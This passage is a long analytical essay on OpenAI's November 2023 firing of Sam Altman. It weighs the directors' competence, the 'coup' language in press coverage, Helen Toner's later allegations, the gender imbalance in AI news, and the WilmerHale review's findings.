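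But the remark didn't answer the executives' real objection, that losing OpenAI over this dispute wouldn't help the mission. Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, but he testified that his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". By that Monday, his view was easier to defend than Toner's because Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. A collapse would probably have moved much of OpenAI's staff to an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit board above it.

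Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever recalled that she was the most supportive of the directors and that he was very unhappy about the idea. The talks were very brief and, as he recalled, ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have let OpenAI's work continue at the expense of its independence, but the directors would have looked less naive if they had considered such options before Friday.

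The directors eventually agreed to bring Altman back rather than let the staff leave, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were content to see OpenAI destroyed. Toner's remark was defensible as an account of a nonprofit director's duty, but it was a terrible way to calm executives who feared for the company.

### What the directors were qualified to do

Most of these failures were in managing a dismissal. The directors needed evidence that would survive a challenge, a plan for Microsoft and the staff, and an explanation they could publish. OpenAI had recruited Toner for her knowledge of AI policy, not for that kind of work. Her research on China was useful to a board that might have to anticipate how governments and competitors would respond to AGI.

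The charge of inexperience fits McCauley even less well. She had been the chief executive of a technology company, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), another summary of Hagey's reporting. By the time of the firing, she had also served on OpenAI's board for five years and helped govern Effective Ventures, though she may never have had to remove a chief executive before.

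Neither Toner nor McCauley was an AI researcher, and according to TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey's reporting, they were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to evaluate the risks of OpenAI's models. The directors spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add, while Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates. One candidate came from Open Philanthropy, and Altman could reasonably have objected to another director with ties to that funder. Still, the year spent trying to recruit someone with more expertise suggests that Toner and McCauley didn't overestimate their own understanding.

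Some of the board's work required persistence more than technical knowledge. Altman once told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. Checking a chief executive's claims in this way is useful oversight, even if the director lacks the expertise to build the model.

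Mowshowitz agrees that the directors botched the firing, but he thinks that treating it mainly as a story of "board incompetence" distracts from Altman's conduct. He adds that Altman also blundered, by letting three allies leave the board without replacing them. Mowshowitz sympathises with the directors and perhaps judges them too leniently, because a board that cannot enforce its decisions cannot oversee a chief executive for long, even if its reasons are good.

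Even so, a board can hire people with most of the skills these directors lacked. An outside law firm could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo before the vote, although that would have made secrecy harder. The interim board hired WilmerHale to investigate only after Altman returned.

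## The view that the directors were doing their job

A board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive even if it handles the dismissal badly. The directors' defenders argue that supervising the chief executive was the board's job, and that much of the press wrote about the firing as if it were a coup. Altman himself had told Bloomberg in the summer of 2023, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Mollman (2023) quoted the remark in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*, two days after the directors fired him.

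### "Coup", "plotters" and "ringleader"

Within hours of the firing, late on Friday 17 November, the investor Ron Conway wrote on X that there had been no "Board coup" like it since Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985, and called it irresponsible. Fortune (2023) quoted him in an article about the comparison with Jobs. WIRED's *Sam Altman's Sudden Exit Sends Shockwaves Through OpenAI and Beyond* (2023) described the firing as "increasingly being perceived as a board coup", without specifying who perceived it that way. Reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* attributed the word to one person "on the Sam side" and said another person thought the firing was the right move.

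At a staff meeting after the firing, at least two OpenAI employees also asked Sutskever whether it amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript cited by The Information. Sutskever said they could call it that and he understood why they had chosen the word, but he disagreed with it. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said. Asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it".

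In politics, a coup is an unlawful seizure of power, often by people who are supposed to obey the government. Taken literally, the word reverses OpenAI's chain of command, since Altman worked for the directors and they already had the authority to dismiss him. "Plotters" and "ringleader" suggest a crime, and a board that has "gone rogue" has exceeded its powers. A reader unfamiliar with OpenAI's structure could easily have concluded from such words that the directors had no right to dismiss Altman.

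Some examples are hard to defend. Fortune ran O'Brien's Associated Press report under a headline in which Brockman accused the board of "going rogue". In the article, Brockman wrote only that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", and nobody accused the directors of exceeding their authority. Six months later, Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, called Toner one of the "ringleaders" of an unsuccessful "coup to overthrow Sam Altman" and D'Angelo one of the "original four plotters". Hetzner still took Toner seriously. He wrote that readers might put her remarks down to sour grapes, but that other people had recently made similarly damaging accusations against Altman.

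ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* also wrongly called Toner a former OpenAI executive. The label makes her sound like a manager who had turned on her boss, but Altman reported to her and the other directors.

The case against the word "coup" is weaker. Business journalists often use "boardroom coup" for any sudden removal planned in secret, whether or not the board had the power to do it. Conway's comparison with Apple seems to use the word this way, and the OpenAI directors had planned the firing in secret and left out their own chair. Even people who sympathised with the directors called it a coup. Platformer's Casey Newton did so in an article arguing that they "were right to worry" about how companies build AI. Scientific American's opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* also used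 the word, but described the real conspirators as the "extremely rich people" who had defanged a nonprofit because they disliked its personnel decisions. In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Fan and Nguyen compared the whole affair to a film full of "intrigue, ousters, political maneuvers".

Other reporters covered the firing without using the word. Business Insider wrote that Altman's board had "fired" him and led with Toner's statement that the directors had not wanted to slow the company down. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* gave her explanation of why a board has to be able to trust its chief executive. These few examples can't establish which wording was more common.

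### What Toner said in 2023

The directors gave a general explanation early on. On the Sunday after the firing, all four wrote in a memo to staff, seen by the New York Times, that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined the board. When Toner (2023) announced her resignation on X on 29 November, she wrote that the decision to fire Altman was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company ...".

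The most popular reply to Toner asked how she had "managed to say literally nothing" in five posts. It drew about 6,500 likes, almost as many as her opening post. The complaint was unkind but partly fair, because Toner had described the board's job without saying how Altman had prevented the directors from doing it.

She gave her first interview to the Wall Street Journal the following week, and Kanebridge News also published it as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. In it she described the company lawyer's warning that the directors would be breaking the law if they didn't resign at once.

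If her account is accurate, it supports the view that the directors were resisting pressure from people they were supposed to supervise, since the lawyer worked for the company and the company answered to the board. But a company lawyer who sincerely believes that the directors are about to destroy the business ought to warn them of the legal consequences. The interview did not include the lawyer's version.

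Toner said the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and had worked hard to keep it going. But she declined to explain in detail why they had voted to fire Altman, did not answer questions about her dealings with him, and would not say whether she would do anything differently. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Altman had offered to apologise for how he had treated her over her research paper, and that he returned to his job without apologising.

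The Journal's headline presented the interview as "her side", while Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman*, focused on what it left out. Both descriptions were reasonable.

### The allegations of May 2024

Toner said much more after WilmerHale finished its review of the firing. On 28 May 2024, the TED AI Show podcast published what she described as her first long interview since then.

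She said the board's job was providing independent oversight, "not just helping the CEO to raise more money". The directors relied on Altman as their "main conduit to the company", she argued, so once they could no longer believe him, they could not oversee anything. This argument depends on Altman having been untrustworthy but not on any particular view about the dangers of AI, which may be why D'Angelo and Sutskever could accept it too.

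Toner's examples included ChatGPT's release, the inaccurate information about safety processes and the attempt to push her off the board. She also said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She added that in October 2023 two executives told the directors they did not trust Altman, spoke of "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots to support their complaints.

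One objection is that a board with doubts about a chief executive can take milder steps than dismissal, such as ordering an investigation, demanding written answers or setting conditions for keeping the job. Toner said the directors had already been trying to improve the board's procedures, and that the two executives saw no point in giving Altman feedback because they did not believe he would change. The directors feared that Altman would undermine any challenge he heard about. If they were right, an open investigation might have led to the removal of the people conducting it, though their fear, even if sincere, may have been mistaken.

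Toner also tried to explain why nearly all of OpenAI's staff had sided with Altman. She said employees heard early on that either he would return at once with a new board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She added that some stood to make a lot of money from the share sale, some loved their teams, and others feared he would retaliate if he came back. These motives are plausible, but employees could have had them and still been right about who should run the company.

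### The exchange in The Economist

Two days before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* in The Economist. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could show other AI companies how to govern themselves. They argued that if any company could govern itself, it was OpenAI, because a nonprofit with a public mission controlled the business. Since even OpenAI had failed, they concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate AI companies.

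The former directors stood by the firing, citing the board's duty to "provide independent oversight", according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety researchers as bad signs. TechSpot highlighted their harshest allegation, that Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

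One weakness in their argument is that OpenAI's experiment may have failed partly because of how the directors handled the firing. A board with better evidence and a better plan might have won. But the employees' financial interests and Microsoft's job offers would have put any board under great pressure, so the failure is at least some evidence about the structure.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers of the new board published a reply in The Economist within days, saying they did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people, including both women, and found that no concern about AI safety had made it necessary to replace Altman. They had themselves found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They also pointed out that ChatGPT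 had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined, but largely agreed with her on regulation, which The Star reported OpenAI had been discussing with governments.

Taylor and Summers had seen far more of the evidence than most commentators, but they were also defending their own decision to keep Altman.

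Marcus objected that the reply refuted a claim the old board never made, since its complaint was about candour rather than safety. He also noted that the reply never used the word "candor" and left out WilmerHale's finding that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. He is right about that omission, and it matters. According to OpenAI's own summary, WilmerHale also concluded that the board's original announcement had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman.

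But Marcus went too far in claiming that Taylor and Summers had not addressed trust at all. They called Altman "highly forthcoming", which answers the charge that he lacked candour. It is a weak answer because their six months with Altman began after the firing, when he knew that people were watching him closely, and Toner's complaints concerned the years before.

Marcus also considered two attacks on Toner misleading and "verging on defamatory". One was the reply in The Economist, and the other was an anonymous post on X, seen about 200,000 times, that accused her of "outright lying". Its author saw a contradiction between her statement that the directors had not wanted OpenAI to fall apart and her earlier remark to executives that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Marcus answered that people can be prepared to accept an outcome in the worst case without wanting it.

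That is a good defence against the anonymous post, which made a direct accusation of dishonesty, but Taylor and Summers do not seem to have come close to defaming anyone. They were unfair to Toner when they disputed her account and left out a finding that helped her, but people are entitled to contradict a critic in public.

### Which allegations had evidence behind them in mid-2024

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* is the most careful contemporary check of the podcast interview. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, and compares each of Toner's claims with what was public at the time.

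| Toner's allegation | Public evidence in mid-2024 | Verdict on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| The board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter | Altman appeared to accept this, but said he had discussed release plans with the board | True, but not clearly serious |
| Altman hid his ownership of the Startup Fund while claiming no financial interest | OpenAI confirmed that the fund was in his name but denied that he had a financial interest in it | Unresolved |
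| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner's word | Serious if true, but no details |
| He lied to directors to get Toner removed | Toner's word and anonymous sources in three publications | Undecided, leaning towards Altman |
| Two executives reported "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots | Toner's word; anonymous sources described similar complaints; Murati denied supporting the firing | Undecided |
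| Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, fired him | Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that it had asked him to leave; its co-founder Paul Graham denied a firing | False |
| Managers at Loopt, his first start-up, twice asked its board to fire him | Anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal | Little weight without more detail |

Only the first two rows contained facts that Altman or OpenAI had acknowledged, and both facts had possible innocent explanations. The Atlantic had reported that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. If Altman also expected so few users, he might not have thought the launch worth announcing to the board. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, and it transferred the fund away from him in April 2024. In public he seems to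 have claimed only that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true. Toner may have been referring to what he told the directors in private.

The allegation that Altman lied about Toner's removal was more detailed. The New York Times reported that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and that when they asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources said, more mildly, that he had left "a misleading perception". The LessWrong writer thought the continued support of Nadella and the new directors counted somewhat in Altman's favour. That is weak evidence, since they had strong reasons to keep him even if the story was true, as the post acknowledged in Nadella's case.

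Toner's worst mistake was probably her claim that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Graham said that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that he agreed to leave Y Combinator when it told him to choose one. Some commenters replied that such an ultimatum amounts to a firing. Toner still presented a disputed story as an established fact, in an interview about Altman's honesty.

The writer concluded that Toner had produced no "smoking gun" and ended up thinking slightly better of Altman. The post has some weaknesses, since its writer owned Microsoft shares and, lacking legal training, asked ChatGPT what WilmerHale meant by saying that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

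A more important problem is that checking claims one at a time is less suited to accusations about a pattern, such as Toner's. She had said Altman could always find an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single case. Suppose each of five incidents has a 70 per cent chance of being innocent. If the incidents are independent, the chance that all five are innocent is about 17 per cent (0.7^5). Real incidents aren't independent, because directors who already distrust someone will interpret the next incident less charitably. But several ambiguous incidents can still justify more suspicion than any one of them would. The writer acknowledged this objection and replied that too much of the evidence was ambiguous. The post also quoted Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, who had written under his own name that Altman lied to him "on various occasions".

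Sutskever's deposition has since confirmed that the screenshots existed, but in mid-2024 a reader who doubted Toner had no way of knowing that.

### How much the directors' silence mattered

Toner's defenders blame the press for making Altman the hero, but Newton wrote in Platformer that the directors' silence had ensured that Altman became the story's "protagonist and hero". One official after another had ruled out a possible reason for the firing, until Altman seemed to have done nothing worse than communicate poorly. Newton had emailed Toner for comment, and she had declined. The staff similarly complained in their letter that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests.

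Conway used the word "coup" on the first night, before anyone knew how little the directors were going to say, so their silence cannot have produced it. The word was still in use after Toner finally gave examples. *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*, Lawler's report on her podcast allegations, carried a summary that referred to "last year's OpenAI coup". When Sutskever's deposition became public, a social-media user quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Sutskever had "plotted" with Murati to remove Altman.

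The directors' silence had more effect on what the stories were about. In December 2023 a headline could be about Toner's refusal to explain herself. By the following summer, Zeff (2024) was headlined *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* and was largely Toner's account of Altman's alleged behaviour. Reporters were evidently willing to publish the directors' case once the directors made it. The LessWrong post noted the irony that Toner and McCauley later criticised OpenAI for releasing so few specifics from the WilmerHale review, when people had criticised their own board for the same thing.

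TIME (2024) found Toner still reluctant to discuss OpenAI in detail in September 2024, though more senior officials than ever were asking for her advice. In November 2023 the directors may have had good reasons to withhold what Murati had given them in confidence. But they could have told reporters that they had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter without exposing Murati.

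## The view that the coverage was sexist or left women out

After the deal left OpenAI's board with no women, commentators began writing about gender and the crisis. They made several distinct complaints: that reporters seldom quoted women, that the press and the industry discounted women's expertise, that women were identified by their husbands, and that critics dismissed both the women who raised safety concerns and the concerns themselves. Much of this criticism was about AI in general and had little to do with how newspapers described Toner and McCauley.

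### How often reporters quoted women

Luba Kassova, a journalist and researcher who co-founded the consultancy AKAS, made the most detailed complaint. The Guardian published her article, "Where are all the 'godmothers' of AI?", on 25 November 2023, four days after the deal. The title plays on "godfather of AI", a nickname for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The GDELT Project, which runs the news database AKAS uses, recommended the article as "a powerful look at whose voices are telling the story of AI" in its blog post *Where Are All The 'Godmothers' Of AI?* (2023).

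Kassova's main figures were these:

- In English-language news about AI, reporters quoted men 3.7 times as often as women.
- The news mentioned Altman twice as often as 42 leading women in AI combined.
- Men made up more than 75 per cent of the people who signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

Kassova's *Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* added to the comparison, drawing on five million online articles from 2023. It looked at 42 women from Time magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, the European politician Margrethe Vestager and the musician Grimes. The English-language press quoted five men (Altman, Brockman, Hinton, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia) eight times as often as all 42 women combined. On average, it therefore quoted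 each man about 67 times as often as each woman (8 ÷ 5 × 42).

That number compares some of the most famous men in technology with a long list of women that includes many academics. Most men in AI rarely appear in the news either. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, an older study of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and in the United States, found that news mentions were heavily concentrated on a few of them. It would be fairer to compare the 42 women with the men on the same Time list, using the median so that Musk and Altman don't skew the result.

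The overall ratio is harder to dismiss. If reporters quote 3.7 men for every woman, women provide about 21 per cent of the voices (1 ÷ 4.7), but women's share is low in most news. UN Women's *Son la mitad del mundo, pero solo una cuarta parte* (2025) put it at about a quarter worldwide, and other counts of particular subjects are close to that. *From Outrage to Opportunity* (Kassova, 2022) examined stories about leadership and the news industry, and *Women’s voices and issues are not being heard in UK general election* (Kassova, 2024) examined coverage of a British campaign. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* examined 4,132 sources in 2,548 news items about AI.

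| News about | Women's share of voices |
|---|---|
| AI, in English, 2023 | About 21% |
| AI, Spanish digital press, 2017–2021 | 24% |
| Leadership, worldwide, 2021 | 25% |
| British general election, first weeks of the 2024 campaign | About 27% |
| The news industry, worldwide, 2021 | 28% |

The methods differ, so small gaps between the rows may not be meaningful. Still, AI news seems to be a slightly worse case of an old problem, and most of the imbalance would probably exist without the firing at OpenAI.

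Women are quoted less often in AI coverage partly because fewer of them work in the field. Women's Agenda's *OpenAI’s refreshed board of Silicon Valley men needs women fast*, an Australian article from the week of the deal, reported that women were 12 per cent of AI researchers and 20 per cent of technical staff at machine-learning companies. On those figures, reporters quote women about as often as they would if they picked technical staff at random. But reporters also need to quote regulators, economists, teachers and people whose jobs are at risk, many of whom are women.

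Famous men account for some of the gap too. When Kassova removed every article that mentioned a main party leader from the British election study, the ratio fell from 2.7 men per woman to 2.2, so most of the imbalance remained. Removing articles that mention Altman or Musk from the AI news sample would show how much of its ratio of 3.7 men per woman comes from a few celebrities.

The shortage of women in newsrooms may be another cause. Kassova reported that women held only 18 per cent of technology editors' jobs in the United States and 23 per cent in Britain. Hiring more women might help a little. According to UN Women, women make up 29 per cent of the people in stories by women journalists and 24 per cent in stories by men, so women reporters also write mostly about men.

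The figure for the staff letter is evidence about whom OpenAI hired and has little to do with journalism. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed, so the signatories' sex ratio was bound to resemble the company's.

Some people thought the crisis had made women in AI more visible. In Verdict's *Where are all the women in AI?*, Rena Bhattacharyya, chief analyst at the research firm GlobalData, called Mira Murati's appointment as interim chief executive a step forward for other women in the field. Murati held the post for only two days. In *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?*, Adamczyk and Abrams (2023) wrote that she was missing from the spotlight after the crisis ended.

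### What the AKAS counts measure

GDELT, the database behind these figures, collects online news from around the world, which researchers can search for words and phrases. For its 2022 study, AKAS counted uses of "she said" and "he said", then divided the "she said" count by the total for both phrases. Figures such as the one for Altman came from searches for people's names.

The pronoun method misses many quotes. If an article about the firing uses "Toner said" and then "he said" for Altman, the method counts only Altman. It also misses quotes introduced with "argued" or "wrote". Over millions of articles, many of these errors should cancel out, unless reporters use pronouns more often for one sex. Perhaps they quote men at greater length and so need a pronoun the second time.

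The GDELT Project used a cruder version of AKAS's method on television news, counting every "he", "him" and "his" against the female equivalents. It called this a "useful, albeit limited, proxy" because it mixes up journalists, guests and the people under discussion. AKAS avoided some of that confusion by requiring the word "said". *The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a more exact method, using software that analyses the language of seven Canadian news sites to tally the men and women they quote. A smaller concern is that GDELT's British sources seemed to lack the Financial Times, as Kassova noted in 2024. This matters a little here because the paper follows OpenAI closely.

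The main limitation of these figures for judging sexism is that they measure women's presence in the coverage, not its tone. An article that called Toner a ringleader and mocked her would still raise women's share of voice if it quoted her twice. The figures also cover a year of AI news, so they can't show how the press treated two directors in one week of November.

A count limited to that week wouldn't settle much either, because Toner and McCauley were hardly speaking to reporters. A journalist can be blamed for not quoting them only if the journalist didn't call them.

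### Women's expertise and the New York Times list

On 3 December 2023 the New York Times published a guide to the people behind the modern AI movement that named twelve people, all men. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, asked on X whether the paper could really "come up with no women", and said she had "binders of them", starting with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *AI experts are roasting the NYT list of ‘who’s who’ in AI* (2023). Swisher was borrowing a phrase Mitt Romney made famous in the 2012 presidential campaign. Li shared the post.

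Li's omission is hard to defend. She created ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that made possible the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, which led to the present AI boom. The Times described the twelve people on its list as researchers, executives and investors who had worked for more than a decade to "fuel AI", and she fits that description. The list was not limited to technical pioneers either. VentureBeat's *Fei-Fei Li and the binders full of women in AI* gives all twelve names, which include the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the Times called an "internet philosopher".

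The VentureBeat writer thought the list "rather silly" but a symptom of a larger problem, and mentioned OpenAI's removal of its only female directors alongside it. In The Conversation's *The AI industry is on the verge of becoming another boys’ club*, Zena Assaad cited the list as an example of the media and the industry together reinforcing a status quo that favours men.

A commentary in Fortune (2024) the following August tried to explain the pattern. It argued that the arrival of ChatGPT had left people unsure whom to believe, so they deferred to technology executives with "large megaphones". Altman, Satya Nadella and Musk, it said, had no graduate degrees or deep experience of AI engineering, but they had the credibility that comes from running well-known companies. Nadella in fact has two master's degrees, but the broader point is sound and applies to the firing. Reporters who assume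 that chief executives are the people who understand AI will probably treat a policy researcher as an oddity for firing one.

Khosla's jibe about "fancy titles" is the clearest case of someone belittling Toner's qualifications, though he was an investor writing an op-ed, not a reporter. Other writers overstated her qualifications. Al-Sibai called her a "machine learning researcher", when her field is AI policy. The Times list is weak evidence of how the press treated Toner or McCauley, since neither had done the kind of work that would put anyone, man or woman, on it.

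The argument over expertise continued when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might add women to the new board. Musk replied that what mattered was "having directors who deeply understand AI and will stand up to Sam". Adamczyk and Abrams called this "the usual pushback". His standard is reasonable, but he wrote as if recruiting women would distract from meeting it, even though two women had lost their seats days earlier for standing up to Altman.

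### McCauley's husband and other personal ties

McCauley is married to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, but no prominent critic seems to have complained in print that coverage of the firing treated her as a film star's wife.

The best example of this habit comes from a web forum rather than the press. *The national security dimension of OpenAI's leadership*, a post on LessWrong, claimed that McCauley had ties to the national-security world because her husband had starred in a film about Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence secrets. Readers pointed out that meeting a few former spies on a film set would not give an actor's wife such ties. A week later the writer conceded that the claim was "pure speculation".

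Meta, the owner of Facebook, later brought up Gordon-Levitt's marriage to McCauley after he took part in a New York Times opinion piece that accused the company of designing chatbots that prey on children. TheWrap's *Meta Suggests Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Against Its AI* reported that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, asked what qualified an actor to discuss AI and suggested it was his wife's former seat on a rival's board. The remark was unfair to both of them. Stone implied that Gordon-Levitt had taken his opinions from McCauley, whereas the LessWrong writer had inferred her connections from him.

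A director's personal ties are sometimes relevant. When Shivon Zilis left OpenAI's board in March 2023, Peterson's report in The Information was headlined *Shivon Zilis, Musk Associate, Leaves OpenAI Board*. Zilis worked for Musk and had twins with him, and he was attacking OpenAI in public, so the connection mattered, even though describing a director by her connection to a man looks demeaning out of context. Lawyers were still asking about it at the trial in 2026. Hinchliffe (2026) reported that Zilis, asked whether her loyalties were divided, replied that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity".

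The same rule has applied to a man, Holden Karnofsky, who gave up his seat on the board because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. These cases differ from McCauley's because they involved a conflict of interest. Gordon-Levitt had no known stake in OpenAI or its competitors in 2023, so naming him could help readers identify McCauley but not understand her vote.

### Safety concerns and the women who raised them

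Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in WIRED in late November 2023 that women are relatively numerous in AI ethics and safety, though scarce in AI as a whole. If that is right, a company or newspaper that treats such work as a nuisance will sideline women even if nobody intends it. Tangermann's *There Are Now Zero Women on OpenAI's Board* repeated another of her remarks from the WIRED article, that AI was "not a very welcoming field for women".

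Women's Agenda agreed that ethics is the one part of AI where women dominate. Brookings' *Recognizing the (un)Hidden Figures in AI*, a later list of notable women, is full of people who work on bias, auditing and accountability. Neither source gives a headcount, but the pattern is plausible.

Several writers applied this kind of reasoning to the board. Women's Agenda described the outcome as a defeat for the "decelerationists", who wanted slower development and stronger safeguards. Adamczyk and Abrams wrote that the deal had expelled directors who approached AI cautiously. The caricature of Toner as an enemy of technology also spread. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the host of the podcast on which she told her story in May 2024 admitted to having thought of her as some kind of anti-tech crusader before concluding that the dispute was about governance.

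But the argument fits these two directors only loosely, because "ethics" and "safety" refer to different communities. Much of the work that women lead concerns harm AI already does, such as facial-recognition systems that fail on darker skin. Toner and McCauley came from the circle around effective altruism, which worries more about future catastrophe, and the two groups have often disagreed. A reporter who dismissed worries about future catastrophe could still take the work on present harm seriously.

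Men who shared the fear of catastrophe were also mocked for it. The Daily Beast ridiculed Sutskever for burning an effigy and Shear for his alarming remarks in the same article that attacked Toner and McCauley. That looks more like contempt for the idea than for women. Writers who cast Toner as a champion of caution, even if they meant it kindly, also accepted an explanation of the firing that she had rejected.

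### Sexism or criticism of the directors' conduct

Few commentators have explicitly called the press's treatment of Toner or McCauley sexist. Most of the criticism about gender concerned OpenAI's new board and the absence of women from AI. Fortune (2023) noted that several women had told WIRED they would not join the board if asked. Even Adamczyk and Abrams thought it "probably a stretch" to call women the losers of the affair, and said instead that women had been "left out".

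Emily Bell, the founding director of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, came closest to a direct accusation. She wrote on X that OpenAI "fires women on the board" while the chair who had overseen the mess stayed. She presumably meant D'Angelo, though Brockman had been chair until Altman's firing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI says Bret, Larry and Adam will work hard* also found it odd that only the two women had gone, when headlines had fixed on all three independent directors and their reported links to effective altruism. Both criticized OpenAI's actions, and neither said that reporters had written about the women in a sexist way.

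Toner's most energetic defenders, Marcus and Mowshowitz, didn't call the coverage sexist either. They could have missed sexism that was there, or they might have avoided the word for fear of changing the subject. But that criticism rests mostly on what readers inferred from the coverage, and much less on any critic's close reading of particular articles.

One reply to the charge of sexism is that people criticised the directors for what they did. Swisher, for example, objected to the absence of women on the New York Times list, and when OpenAI announced its interim board she wrote, "Now let’s add some women pls." Yet she was also scornful of the directors who had fired Altman, writing that "a clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery" (quoted by Marcus in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*). Marcus thought she was wrong about Altman, and later evidence has supported his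 view more than hers, but her insult was aimed at the whole board, which consisted of two men and two women.

The complaints about the directors' silence and their hurried process also had nothing to do with gender. Murati and Sutskever, who had both complained about Altman, criticized the process too.

This defence convincingly explains why the directors had a bad press, but not how the blame was divided among them. All four voted for the firing and kept quiet about their reasons, so if the criticism was only about conduct, D'Angelo and Sutskever should have received about as much of it as Toner and McCauley, and in much the same language.

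## What documents and sworn testimony show about why the board acted

How much blame each of the four directors deserved depends partly on who wanted Altman gone, and why. In November 2023 reporters had little evidence beyond the board's one sentence about Altman's candour. Since then a law firm has reviewed OpenAI's records, journalists have obtained internal memos, and most of the main figures have testified under oath. The evidence suggests that the board acted mainly because it distrusted Altman, and that Sutskever is much more likely to have initiated the firing than either Toner or McCauley.

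### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing. Three months later OpenAI published a summary of the results. The lawyers had interviewed former directors, executives and advisers to the old board, and had also looked into some management problems they found themselves.

They concluded that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him. They found that the firing did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners. The finding about the pace of development matters most, because people who explained the firing by ideology usually said the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down.

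OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't check which documents or interviews led the lawyers to rule out safety as a reason for the board's decision, or tell whether the lawyers thought Altman had lied. The summary is compatible with a breakdown in trust caused by a dishonest chief executive, overly suspicious directors, or a misunderstanding.

WilmerHale's client also had reasons to prefer certain findings. The committee was deciding whether to stand by Altman, whom OpenAI had already rehired. A finding that the old board considered OpenAI's products unsafe would also have alarmed customers and regulators. Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who hired the firm, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

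Toner and McCauley, who had no reason to help the new board, have also said they stopped trusting Altman. After the review they issued a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The old and new boards disagreed about whether Altman deserved to be fired, but gave much the same account of what the dispute was about.

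WilmerHale was more critical of the directors' methods. It found that they had rushed the decision without warning the people it would affect most, holding a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that they had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", a phrase that does not appear in the written summary.

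WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are consistent, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for reasons that do not oblige it to, but they allowed for very different headlines. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) stated in its first sentence that the review had cleared Altman only of wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, led with the directors' failure to see how disruptive the firing would be. An editor could just as accurately have written that the review upheld the board's right to fire him.

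### Hagey's account

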